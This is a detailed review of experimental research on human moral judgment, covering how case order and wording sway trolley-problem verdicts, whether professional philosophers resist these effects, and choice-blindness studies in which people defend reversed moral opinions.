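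However, the effect vanished when they asked another 333 people whether the person had broken a household rule against breaking teacups, even though these participants saw throwing a cup as the clearer violation. The lack of an order effect can't be a general feature of questions about rules, because with human victims people were somewhat more likely to say that diverting the trolley broke the rule "not to kill" when they had judged Push first (d = 0.29, p = 0.053). None of the three explanations accounts for all the results.

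Mihailov and colleagues also paired Switch with Drop, which involves human victims but no physical contact. Ratings of the two cases differed more when Switch came first, but neither case's rating changed significantly by itself. They cite this as further evidence against the emotional explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the teacup result because dropping a man in front of a train is still unpleasant to imagine.

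### When judgments move away from the earlier case

In all the experiments described so far, any clear change brought the second judgment closer to the first. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports one change of this kind and one in the opposite direction. In its first study, 199 people decided whether a hospital could let a patient end his life on its premises so that his organs could save two others. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, average acceptability was 58% if participants saw this case first and 43% if they saw it after a case in which the patient had depression. Acceptability was low for the depression case in both positions.

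The second study involved shipwrecked sailors who kill and eat a crewmate to survive. In one case, the crew draw lots and the captain loses. In the other, the captain and the mate secretly agree to kill the apprentice. About 200 people rated how reasonable it was for the killers to plead that circumstances had forced them to act. The average rating for the apprentice case was 51.5 out of 100 when people judged it first and 36.2 when they judged it after the more acceptable lottery. Ratings of the lottery case did not change significantly with the order. A third study confirmed that people judge the killing of the apprentice more harshly after the lottery. Of the participants who saw only the apprentice case, 71% convicted, compared with 92% of those who had judged the lottery first.

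A wish for consistency can't explain this, because it would bring the two verdicts closer together. When participants in the second study were asked which of two principles they preferred, only 12% chose treating similar cases alike over deciding each case on its merits. Wiegmann and Waldmann's theory doesn't explain it either, because it only allows the first case to make the verdict on the second more similar.

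The lottery case may instead have made people notice that the sailors had a fairer way to choose. It could be reasonable to be influenced in this way, and Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, reject the argument that order effects make intuitive judgments unreliable. But when a prosecutor simply pointed out that the sailors could have drawn lots, 75% convicted, hardly more than without the reminder. Either people need to work through the lottery case to appreciate the point, or something else makes the apprentice case look worse by comparison. Until someone finds out which, it will be hard to predict whether the first case in a new pair will pull judgments of the second towards it or push them away.

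## Professional philosophers given the same tests

The people in the order experiments were mostly students and online volunteers, many of whom had probably never thought about a trolley case before. Philosophers who use such cases as evidence can reply that trained philosophers' judgments about them are stable, even if the public's are not, so the experiments tell us little about experts. This reply is called the expertise defence.

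Its supporters often compare philosophy with mathematics. Most people have poor intuitions about infinite sets, but nobody distrusts mathematicians because of this. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, finds an early version of the idea in Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that a professional ethicist can be a moral expert because she knows the concepts and arguments and has plenty of time to think. Later defenders name more specific skills, such as spotting an ambiguity in a case or telling which of its details matter. Jonathan Weinberg and other experimental philosophers doubt that a philosophical career teaches these skills, because it provides the wrong kind of feedback. A philosopher who misjudges Push faces no consequence comparable to losing a chess game after misjudging a position.

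Tobia and colleagues point out that the defence works only if philosophers' intuitions both differ from other people's and are less open to irrelevant influences. Rini adds that philosophers might have reactions as unstable as everyone else's and still make better use of them, by discarding the ones they don't trust. Rawls already required something like this of considered judgments, which in his 1951 account also had to stay the same over time. Finding that philosophers' reactions shift with the order of cases is therefore evidence against philosophers having better intuitions, but not against their making better use of them. Testing that means looking at what philosophers do with their reactions, such as which principles they accept.

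It was unclear from earlier research how philosophers would do. They score unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short maths problems with tempting wrong answers. But one study found that intelligence analysts, who also reason for a living, were more likely than college students to show a framing effect in the disease problem.

### Philosophers, other academics and everyone else

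Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, compared professional philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside academia. The philosophers had graduate degrees in philosophy and came mostly from well-regarded doctoral departments, whose chairs had forwarded the invitation to take part.

Besides trolley cases, participants judged two other kinds of pairs. In moral luck pairs, the same conduct has different results, as when one drunk driver hits a tree and another hits a girl. In action-omission pairs, someone either causes harm or fails to prevent it, for example by snatching a drowning person's life vest or not offering him one. The table shows how many people gave Push and Switch the same rating on a seven-point scale.

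| Group | Switch first | Push first | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 53% | 68% | 15 |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% | 16 |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance, especially in the last row, which comes from a subgroup of only 91 people. Across all three kinds of pairs, philosophers tended to show slightly *larger* order effects than the others, though the difference was only marginally significant.

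At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect. This comes closer to testing whether philosophers make better use of their reactions, because a philosopher who knows the doctrine could rely on her settled view of it and ignore her latest reactions. By then everyone had read the same cases, and only the order differed. But 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first (p = 0.02).

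The gap grew when Schwitzgebel and Cushman also considered the order of the moral luck cases. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 70% endorsed double effect when both pairs came in the order that encourages people to see a difference, and 28% when both came in the opposite order. Among people with a philosophy PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

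Schwitzgebel thinks that many philosophers judged the cases under the influence of their order and then used their philosophical skill to rationalize those verdicts, picking a principle that justified them. One reader, Jeremy Pierce, objected that fitting principles to verdicts is how moral philosophy works if, as he believes, cases come before principles. Someone who has just rated Push and Switch alike has a reason to reject a doctrine that separates them. Schwitzgebel replied that a rationalized principle may still be true, but he is bothered that the philosophers' support for it depends on something they would not accept as a reason. They may be reasoning properly from verdicts that the order of the questionnaire has already shaped.

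The other results did not form a clear pattern, however. Order changed philosophers' endorsement of double effect and of a principle about moral luck, but not of one about actions and omissions, and non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern. In both action-omission scenarios, the order effects went in the opposite direction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had not predicted that the order of moral luck cases would affect opinions about double effect. With so many combinations to examine, a p-value of 0.02 for one of them is fairly weak evidence.

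### A larger sample and time to think

Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their 2015 study to give philosophers every chance to do better. They wrote to American departments they hadn't contacted before and got answers from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all with PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialized in ethics.

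Everyone judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. They then chose between programmes in two scenarios modelled on the disease problem, one about a disease expected to kill 800 people and the other about a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. Each person read one scenario in the "saved" wording and the other in the "die" wording. They then answered questions about moral principles and, finally, about how well they already knew the material.

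Half the participants were in a reflection condition. Before they started, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them for considered answers and told them to think about arguments on both sides, variants of each case and other ways of describing it. After each case, they saw a reminder and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds in the control condition.

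Among philosophers and other academics combined, presentation order shifted ratings of Switch by one point, from 3.2 to 4.2, as described at the start. Seeing Switch second instead of first also raised the share who rated both cases the same, from 24% to 45% for Push and Switch and from 46% to 70% for Drop and Switch.

The sample was also large enough to detect a small effect that the smaller experiments could have missed. People judged pushing slightly more leniently after they had judged Switch. Push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 after Switch (d = 0.18), and Drop went from 4.8 to 4.3 (d = 0.31). A wish for consistency would explain this, but Wiegmann and Waldmann's account of causal paths doesn't predict it.

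Reflection changed people's verdicts without making them resistant to order. In the reflection condition, 39% rated the two trolley cases alike, compared with 54% in the control condition, so people who took longer drew more distinctions. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the gap between the two orders was any smaller. They also found no sign that reflection helped philosophers in particular. (A minute and a half is long for a questionnaire and short for philosophy, so this says little about what a week of thought would do.)

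The wording of the disease and meltdown scenarios had a large effect on philosophers' choices. In the first scenario they saw, 79% chose the risky programme under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The gap was 47 points for philosophers and 40 for the other academics, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Familiarity, settled opinions and ethics specialists

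Perhaps the average philosopher is the wrong person to test. Someone who works on ancient logic may know no more about trolleys than a chemist does. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore asked about experience, and the answers show that most of the philosophers did know the material:

| Share of philosophers claiming | Trolley problems and double effect | Framing effects and loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
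| Familiarity | 77% | 62% |
| A stable opinion beforehand | 40% | 26% |
| Expertise | 20% | 13% |

None of these groups showed detectably smaller effects than the remaining philosophers. In the trolley cases, the trend was towards larger effects. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second (N = 99). Among all other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%.

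With about 50 specialists in each order, the true gap between orders could be anywhere from roughly 12 to 48 points, so it is hard to believe that the specialists were immune. But the result does not show that studying ethics makes people easier to sway. The difference between specialists and other philosophers was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and it was one of eleven such comparisons.

These results do not rule out some advantage for philosophers. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 39% and 53% for philosophers as a whole, a shift of 14 points, while the pooled figures imply a shift of about 27 points for the other academics. Both estimates assume that each group split evenly between the two orders. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report a trend towards smaller order effects in philosophers, but it was not significant (p = 0.08), and in 2012 the trend ran the other way.

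Their sample was less able to detect such differences than it appears. They calculate that they had a 95% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.23 for the interaction between order and philosophical training, which measures how much the order effect differs between philosophers and others. But their regression codes both order and training as 1 or −1, so an interaction of that size means that the odds ratio for order in one group is 1.23 to the fourth power, or about 2.3, times that in the other. For the comparisons between subgroups of philosophers, one odds ratio had to be roughly three to five times the other to give them even an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

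The evidence on wording is firmer. By the same conversion, the framing effect, again measured as an odds ratio, was between 0.75 and 2 times as strong in philosophers as in other academics. That range does not include a large advantage for philosophers.

### The result that did not come back

The most striking claim of the 2012 study, that case order changed which principle philosophers accept, did not replicate in 2015. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62% of those who saw Push or Drop first. This 3-point difference is in the opposite direction from the 16-point gap found in 2012. The confidence interval runs from 12 points in the new direction to 6 points in the original one, which excludes a repeat of the 2012 gap.

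Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention several differences that might explain the failure. In 2015 they dropped the moral luck and action-omission cases, put the disease and meltdown scenarios between the trolley cases and the question about double effect, and told half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, meaning that they saw Push instead of Drop, were not told to reflect and did not know the earlier research on philosophers. Of these, 22 of 40 (55%) endorsed the doctrine in one order and 14 of 26 (54%) in the other. The group is too small to settle whether order had an effect, since the confidence interval for the difference runs from −26 to +23 points.

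The first result was uncertain too. A gap of 16 points with p = 0.02 is compatible with a true gap of about 3 to 30 points, so an effect of around 5 points, too small to cause much alarm, would fit both studies. The larger gap, 70% against 28%, depended on the moral luck cases, which the 2015 study did not include.

Non-philosophers endorsed double effect *more* often when they saw Push or Drop first (58%) than when they saw Switch first (51%). Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they also found this in 2012 and can't explain it.

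Principles did shift with which cases people had seen. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether it is better, worse or the same to help several people by harming one in a personal, face-to-face way rather than a less personal one. Of the philosophers who had judged Drop, 32% answered "better", compared with 22% of those who had judged Push (p = 0.02 for the whole pattern of answers). Judging Push seems to have reminded some of them what harming a person face to face is like.

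The choice of case also affected how many non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, with 60% doing so after Push and 50% after Drop. The doctrine treats Push and Drop alike. But Push feels worse than Drop, and so less like Switch, and people who have just noticed a large difference between cases may accept whatever principle would justify it. Among philosophers, the figures were 63% and 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.

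### Learning, memory and the journal Synthese

The journal Synthese published two critiques of this research, and Schwitzgebel answered both in December 2015. Horne and Livengood, who dispute the sceptical reading of order effects, reserve the term "genuine ordering effect" for a difference that remains after everyone has seen all the cases. If the experimenter asks for a verdict after each case, the groups judge Switch with different information, because only those who see it second know about Push. They may have learned something from Push that bears on Switch, which is not irrational.

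Schwitzgebel accepts that most studies of novices do not rule this out. But he thinks it unlikely that many professional philosophers learned anything from a brief questionnaire that would justify changing their minds about such well-known cases. He adds that the question about double effect came after all the cases, so the 2012 result is a genuine ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition. He is right, but he and Cushman had just failed to reproduce that result. Without it, his answer depends on the claim that experts had nothing to learn. That is plausible for the 77% who already knew trolley problems and double effect, and their judgments shifted no less than the others' did.

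Horne and Livengood also observe that perception shows order effects, so if we had to reject every kind of judgment that order can influence, we would have to distrust perception too. Schwitzgebel agrees that this would be silly, and says that everything depends on how large and common the effects are. He and Cushman had found order effects in every type of scenario they tried, usually shifting 10% to 20% of opinions.

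Order can also be evidence. For example, a smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile. Schwitzgebel doubts that this is true of trolley cases shown to specialists, and it is hard to see what the order of two imaginary cases could reveal about either one.

Their last objection is that a pair of dilemmas in a questionnaire won't have a lasting influence on anyone's philosophy. Schwitzgebel agrees, but says the worry is that philosophers' opinions are unstable. An opinion that changes between Monday and Thursday depending on what the philosopher read just before is unstable, even if no single questionnaire has changed it for good.

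Joachim Horvath, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, raised a related doubt about whether the instability often arises in philosophers' actual work, since they hardly ever judge several cases in quick succession with no guiding question. The trolley literature may be an exception, because it routinely presents cases in series. In one of Thomson's cases, the sidetrack loops back to the main track, so that the body of the one person on the sidetrack has to stop the trolley. Most moral philosophers think diverting the trolley is permissible there. Michael Otsuka suggested in 2008 that they might think so only because Thomson introduced the loop alongside Switch. When he gave his students a looping case after one resembling Push, before they had heard of Switch, most of those who raised a hand said turning the trolley was wrong.

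A show of hands without a comparison group is only suggestive. In a preliminary look at published trolley papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman saw no strong connection between the order in which a paper presented the cases and its author's conclusion.

Thomson's own change of mind about Switch is harder to classify. It came after she considered a version in which the bystander could also turn the trolley onto herself. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci reports that when people judge this version first, they no longer find it permissible to flip the switch in the ordinary case. Schwitzgebel insists that revising a view after years of hard thought is quite different from reacting to the last thing one read, and that is no doubt true for Thomson. But a reader who follows her from the new case to the old one may be learning from a good argument or showing an order effect, and we can't tell which from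 the shift in verdicts alone.

### Why didn't they just remember?

Rini's critique starts from a puzzle: philosophers' answers changed with the order of the questions, even though philosophers who know the trolley cases should be able to remember their answers, and order shouldn't affect what they remember. Peter Singer, for example, has written for decades about whether it is consistent to save a drowning child in front of you while giving nothing to relieve global poverty. If someone asked him about this at a conference, it would be very strange for him to need a moment to work out his answer, because he could simply remember it. Non-philosophers have no old answers to recall, so the two groups are not doing the same task.

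She considered four explanations for the 2012 results. Schwitzgebel's replies draw partly on the 2015 study, which he and Cushman had designed with an early version of her paper in mind:

- *The participants weren't really philosophers.* This is unlikely, because most of them answered within a few days of the departmental emails.
- *They were careless.* The median time was 40 seconds for the first scenario and 34 for the second, which is enough for a short text. Making people wait and reflect in 2015 didn't help either.
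- *They had never formed an opinion on these cases.* Those who said in 2015 that they already knew the cases, or already had a stable opinion, showed no smaller effects.
- *Their opinions vary from one occasion to the next.* Schwitzgebel favours this explanation.

Rini thinks that some combination of the last two is right, but she doesn't find this threatening. A philosopher who knows that her reactions to trolley cases vary can avoid building a theory on them. The variation is a problem only if the people whose verdicts shift also claim that their intuitions are reliable. Schwitzgebel answers that, on the 2015 evidence, philosophers can't tell which group they belong to.

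She replied that asking people whether their opinion is "stable" is a poor way to find out. Admitting to unstable professional opinions is embarrassing, so some who said yes may have said no if the questionnaire had made clear that there was nothing wrong with it. She would rather test philosophers who rely on particular intuitions in their work and believe those intuitions to be reliable. She has a point, since the subgroup comparisons could reliably detect only large differences, but the trend does not support her.

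Other readers disputed her starting point. They argued that memory is malleable, and that experiments are needed to test whether experts recall an old answer or produce a new one, and whether order affects recall.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman share part of Rini's suspicion. They expect the effects to disappear at some level of expertise, and they would be surprised to see them in Thomson or in John Martin Fischer, who has also published on these cases, but it would be hard to find enough such people for an experiment. Schwitzgebel adds that the few specialists who write about trolleys may matter less than the philosophers who read their work, because readers decide which arguments the profession accepts.

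### Five biases in expert ethicists

Horvath had suggested in 2010 that philosophical training might sharpen people's handling of thought experiments. He later tested moral philosophers himself, together with Alex Wiegmann, who had run many of the order experiments. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, gave expert ethicists and laypeople five moral scenarios, each adapted from a well-known bias:

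- *Focus* describes the same action as saving some people or as killing someone.
- *Prospect* is a version of the disease problem.
- *Accounting* draws on mental accounting, the habit of treating equal gains or losses differently according to the category people put them in.
- *Perspective* changes who is acting, the participant or someone else.
- *Decoy* adds an option that should make no difference to how people compare the others.

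In the Focus scenario, a man on a pier can make loud noises to lure a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman in the water. Participants rated how much they agreed that he should make the noises, "which will result in" either the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed, depending on the wording.

Horvath and Wiegmann preregistered their study and recruited as many laypeople as there were experts who gave usable answers. Each participant saw either all five scenarios in the wording expected to raise agreement or all five in the wording expected to lower it. The scenarios always appeared in the same order. Decoy came last because it includes an option resembling Push, which might have influenced answers to any scenario after it.

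Taken together, the biases influenced both groups. The overall effect was somewhat larger in laypeople, but not significantly. Individually, only the Prospect scenario significantly affected the ethicists, while both Prospect and Focus affected laypeople. By a more lenient one-sided test, the ethicists showed a bias in three scenarios (Prospect, Accounting and Decoy) and laypeople in four.

Perspective influenced neither group. In research by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, switching between "Jim" and "you" had shifted philosophers and laypeople in opposite directions. Horvath and Wiegmann think this effect is probably not real, and they mention another failed replication. A companion finding that a clean smell also shifts the two groups' moral judgments in opposite directions deserves equal caution, because research on disgust has held up badly.

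The ethicists did have an advantage in two scenarios, Prospect (p = 0.006) and Focus, where the effect was smaller in experts. This is a direct comparison of the effects, which is needed because an effect that is significant in only one group may still be about the same size in both. Schwitzgebel asked whether these differences would survive a correction for testing several scenarios at once. Wiegmann answered that the difference for Prospect would, but the one for Focus would not. (He gives the p-value for Focus as 0.18, presumably a slip for 0.018, since 0.18 would not have been significant even without a correction.) He would still bet on the Focus result replicating.

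One commenter argued that the Focus wording may be relevant, because describing an action as a killing may imply that the man intends to kill, and actions done with that intention are usually wrong. Wiegmann conceded that people may be using a sensible rule of thumb that gives the wrong answer here. Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests such an intention, so laypeople who infer one are misreading the case, and the ethicists would still be better at understanding what they read.

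The smaller effect for Prospect conflicts with the 2015 study, in which philosophers reacted to the wording of such scenarios at least as strongly as other academics. Schwitzgebel wondered whether chance, the materials or the participants could explain the conflict. The comparison groups did differ. Horvath and Wiegmann compared ethicists with laypeople, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with people who also had graduate degrees. If long education in any subject makes people a little less sensitive to wording, ethicists would seem less sensitive than laypeople but no less sensitive than people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Testing this would require giving all three groups the same scenarios.

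Horvath and Wiegmann call the advantage "cold comfort" for the expertise defence. Philosophers can't tell by reflection alone which influences they resist, and Horvath and Wiegmann would not have guessed the pattern themselves. Before he learned of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's work, Wiegmann had expected that the wording of the disease problem would not affect philosophers, but it had the largest effect of the five.

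## People who defend the reverse of their own moral answer

Choice blindness experiments intervene after someone has answered, unlike wording and order, which affect an answer while it is being formed. Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported the first of these experiments, on facial attractiveness rather than morality, in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of these trials per person, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. People noticed 13% of these switches at once, and no more than 26% by any measure. Otherwise they usually explained why they had preferred the face they had just turned down. Some explanations fitted only the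 wrong face, such as dark hair when the person had picked a blonde, so they can't have been the reasons for the original choice.

Few people need to remember which of two strangers they found more attractive, but people argue about their moral opinions and sometimes vote on them. One would therefore expect moral opinions to be harder to switch.

### The slip of paper

Hall and colleagues tested this with 160 people, aged 17 to 69, whom they approached in a park. Half rated 12 general moral principles, adapted from an existing psychological questionnaire. The other half rated 12 statements that applied those principles to issues in the Swedish news. Hall and colleagues expected people to accept more reversals of the principles, since an abstract principle leaves more room for exceptions. These are some of the reversals, slightly shortened:

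| | Statement people rated | Statement they found later |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare | Promoting citizens' welfare matters more than protecting their personal integrity |
| Principle | An action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible | An action that might harm the innocent is not permissible |
| Issue | Governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale | Governments should be permitted to monitor e-mail on a large scale |
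| Issue | Harbouring immigrants who are due for deportation is deplorable | Harbouring immigrants who are due for deportation is commendable |

The questionnaire had two pages and was attached to a clipboard. On the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper with the original statements covered reversed versions of them. Participants rated the statements, folded the page over the back of the clipboard and went on to the second page. Stronger glue on the back of the clipboard held the slip there, so when participants turned back to the first page, their ratings were now next to the reversed statements.

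The experimenter then asked them to read three statements aloud, two of which had changed, and explain their ratings. After each one, the experimenter summed up the rating in a question ("so you do agree that...?") so that nobody could accept a reversal just by misunderstanding the scale.

### How many reversals people accepted

Hall and colleagues excluded 36 reversals in which the participant had given a rating of 5, because that midpoint means the same thing for a statement and its reverse. They lost another 13 to technical failures, leaving 271 reversals.

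Hall and colleagues counted a reversal as noticed at once if the participant gave any sign of noticing, for example by changing the rating or saying that she must have misread the statement the first time. After the survey, they asked participants what they thought of the questionnaire and whether anything had seemed odd. Finally, they demonstrated the trick and asked whether participants had suspected anything like it. Those who said yes had to point out the altered statements, and the reversals they identified counted as noticed afterwards. The researchers classed all other reversals as accepted.

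| | Noticed at once | Noticed afterwards | Total noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| Both | 41.3% | 4.4% | 47.2% |

These figures don't quite agree with each other or with the text of the paper. The text gives 8% for principles noticed afterwards, not 10.6%, and the first two figures in the bottom row add up to 45.7%, not 47.2%. Hall and colleagues also mention corrections in which people reinterpreted the statement, but the table has no column for them. A few such cases, included in some figures but not others, would explain both gaps. Whichever figures are used, people accepted slightly more than half of the reversals.

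In the best-known result, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. This is higher than the share of reversals accepted because most people had two chances to miss one. It works out to about 110 people accepting roughly 143 reversals, so only about 30 people, or a fifth of the sample, accepted both.

Indifference doesn't easily explain these results. The average rating on accepted reversals was 2.8 or 7.2, depending on which side of the scale the person had marked, so the typical reversal moved an opinion by 4.4 points on a nine-point scale. People noticed more often when they had given a stronger rating, but they still missed 31.4% of reversals at the very ends of the scale, where complete agreement with a statement became complete agreement with its opposite.

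Hall and colleagues point out that reversing a rating of 9 moves the opinion by eight points, while reversing a 6 moves it by only two. The survey therefore can't show whether people noticed more reversals of strong ratings because they held those opinions more firmly or because the change was larger.

Participants also said how strong their moral opinions were in general, but this did not predict who would notice the reversals. Politically active people immediately noticed more reversals if they had rated current issues than if they had rated principles. Hall and colleagues found no difference between principles and issues among the other participants, although they had expected one. The result for politically active people may not be reliable, since Strandberg and others later found no advantage for them in an experiment on political opinions.

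Some of the reversals are also less complete than they look, because a person can reject both "deplorable" and "commendable". Someone who thinks that harbouring immigrants is merely permissible would disagree with both descriptions, so she could consistently accept the reversal. Nobody can consistently reject both "forbidden" and "permitted", so if the difference in wording mattered much, people should have accepted some reversals far more often than others. Hall and colleagues found no differences between statements, but with only about 34 reversals per statement on average, they could have missed a moderate difference.

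### Arguments for the other side

People may accept a reversed answer but still argue for their original view. To find out how often this happened, Hall and colleagues transcribed the recorded explanations and removed the experimenter's words and any direct mention of the rating. Three raters who did not know the original answers independently judged how strongly each explanation agreed or disagreed with the statement, using the same scale from 1 to 9.

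When nothing had been changed, the raters' scores correlated at 0.59 with the participants' own ratings. When participants accepted a reversal, the scores correlated at 0.71 with the switched ratings. So the stronger the agreement their switched marks suggested, the more strongly people tended to argue.

Hall and colleagues counted an explanation as defending the reversed position only if all three raters agreed that it did. By this standard, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. These participants made up roughly three-quarters of those who accepted any reversal.

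The blind scoring is good evidence of what people said but weaker evidence of what they believed, because most people can argue briefly for either side of a familiar issue. Participants had also just read the statement aloud and been told by the experimenter that they agreed with it, so arguing for it was the natural way to continue the conversation.

Hall and colleagues think the results challenge a popular theory of moral judgment, Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, in which people judge right and wrong by quick intuitions and construct their reasons afterwards. The fluent defences of reversed answers fit the claim that reasons are constructed afterwards. But if people had strong gut feelings about surveillance or deportation, the reversed statement should have felt wrong as soon as they read it out. Hall and colleagues conclude that arguing, even after the fact, plays a larger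 part in moral judgment than such theories allow.

Hall and colleagues are more hesitant to draw conclusions about opinions in general. They do not accept that an opinion is real only if its owner notices when someone reverses it, which would mean that a large share of Swedes have no real opinion on the most visible moral issues of the day. Nor do they accept that the rating scale failed to capture what people think. It was an ordinary scale, and researchers routinely draw conclusions from differences much smaller than 4.4 points. They suggest studying whether choice blindness predicts which opinions people will act on.

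### Wrong about her opinion, or holding a new one

Suppose a woman marked 9 for forbidding mass surveillance and is now explaining why governments need it. Philosophers have interpreted this behaviour in two ways. On the *choice error* reading, she still opposes surveillance and is mistaken about her own opinion. On the *choice change* reading, seeing her mark beside "permitted" has given her a new opinion, and her only mistake is assuming that she held it all along.

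Choice error would be a striking failure of self-knowledge, because the participant would be sincerely defending a view she does not hold. Under choice change, she can say correctly what she thinks, but her opinion is very unstable, since false information about her earlier answer was enough to reverse it. Either way, she is confabulating if she presents her new arguments as the reasons for her original answer.

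One argument for choice change is that we normally believe people who say what they think and give sensible reasons. If someone says she prefers one jam and can explain why, having said something else earlier doesn't show that she is wrong about her preference now. People often change their minds without knowing why. This seems right for jam, but the argument depends on the second statement being as sincere as the first, and in the survey an experimenter had just told participants what their opinion was.

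Later choices also provide evidence. People who accept a rejected face as their choice become more likely to choose it if they see the same pair again, and accepting a reversed political opinion can also influence later answers. The philosopher Dominic Lopes explains the result for faces by saying that people come to prefer a face because they believe they chose it. This change in preference is hard to explain as a pure choice error, because the original preference should then return as soon as the person chooses again.

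However, her opinion may not have changed as soon as she read the page. She could have misremembered her answer at first, then argued for the reversed one and been persuaded by her own arguments. That would be choice error for the first few seconds and choice change afterwards. The moral survey does not show whether this happened, because Hall and colleagues did not ask people to rate the statements again before explaining the trick. They do suggest that the new opinions might have lasted if nobody had told the participants about it.

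### Noticing and saying nothing

Both readings assume that the woman did not notice the switch. But she may have known that she had marked the opposite and gone along with the page anyway, which is called covert detection. If this was common, the survey is much weaker evidence about moral opinions than it seems.

Hall and colleagues tried to make objecting easy. They told participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their views. Participants could also correct an answer without accusing anyone, since everyone has misread a form before. The researchers also argue that the final question, asked after the demonstration, gave people a reason to claim *too many* detections, because saying "I did notice" let them avoid admitting that they had unknowingly argued for the wrong side. In the researchers' experience, people who show no sign of noticing are visibly surprised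 to learn about the trick, and they doubt that so many could be acting.

In the face experiment, Johansson and colleagues also asked participants who had voiced no suspicion whether they would notice if the faces in a study were secretly switched. Of those who had missed every switch, 84% thought they would. Many seemed astonished to hear that they had just taken part in such a study.

However, the experimenters relied on their own impressions to judge whether people were surprised. Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for a measure that does not depend on what people choose to say. Pupils widen when a person is surprised, so the team used an eye tracker to record pupil size while people looked at the picture they had supposedly chosen.

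In Grassi and colleagues' first experiment, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and picked the one they thought had scored higher in a photography competition. In eight trials, the computer then showed the rejected photograph for five seconds before the participant explained the choice. The second experiment was similar, with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces. Afterwards, the researchers explained the switches and asked everyone to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet showing all of them. This is a stricter check than in 2005, when only people who said they had noticed something went through the pictures.

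| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Switches that people reported at once | 56% | 60% |
| Switches that they picked out afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| *Unreported* switches that they picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Ordinary pairs that they picked out by mistake | 3% | 9% |

In the photograph experiment, participants had clearly noticed most of the switches they didn't object to. Ten people never objected to a switch, yet they later picked out an average of 6.7 of the eight. Nine of the ten said they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. One participant reacted to the first two switches with audible surprise and then calmly explained a choice they had never made. Thirty of the 41 participants mentioned the switches before anyone had told them, when the experimenter asked only whether anything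 about the experiment had struck them as special, which makes it less likely that they were claiming in hindsight to have noticed.

People's pupils also widened more for switched pictures than for ordinary ones, and Grassi and colleagues found no difference in widening between switches that people reported at once and those they didn't. In the face experiment, pupils widened even for switches that people neither reported nor picked out later.

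Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence of covert detection and estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of all unreported switches. That figure combines very different results for photographs (115 of 138) and faces (20 of 68). The face trials are closer to the 2005 experiment, and their evidence for covert detection is less clear.

In the face experiment, people later picked out only 53% of the switches they had reported, so the memory test probably also missed many that they had noticed but not reported. But some correct answers must have been guesses. If people remembered the switches they silently noticed as well as the ones they reported, and picked the others by chance as often as they wrongly picked ordinary pairs, they silently noticed about 47% of the unreported switches of faces and about 96% of those of photographs. These figures are rough, but they suggest that people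 noticed nearly every switch when the pictures were memorable and missed a fair number when they were not.

Pupil size can't settle the remaining cases. In the photograph experiment, only 16 usable trials, from 11 people, involved a switch that the participant neither reported nor picked out later. The dilation in these trials was not statistically significant, but a real effect could easily go undetected in so few trials. The meaning of a wider pupil is also disputed. Pärnamets and others had already found wider pupils on unreported switches in 2023 and interpreted this as a sign of extra mental effort without awareness. Grassi and colleagues reply that nearly all their participants said they had noticed. This is persuasive for the photographs but much less so for the faces, where people could pick out few of the unreported switches.

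### What this would mean for the survey in the park

Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use magic tricks. A person at a computer can attribute a wrong picture to a software fault or an odd experiment, but someone holding a sheet of paper with her own mark on it has good evidence of what she thought, and she may sensibly trust it over her memory.

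The computer experiments also had more switches than the survey, eight rather than two, and people became more likely to object as the switches went on. The first switched photograph is therefore the fairest comparison with the survey. Only 10 of the 41 participants objected to it at the time, although 31 picked it out afterwards. Some of the 31 may have understood the first switch only after seeing another, and people in the park had little chance to do that.

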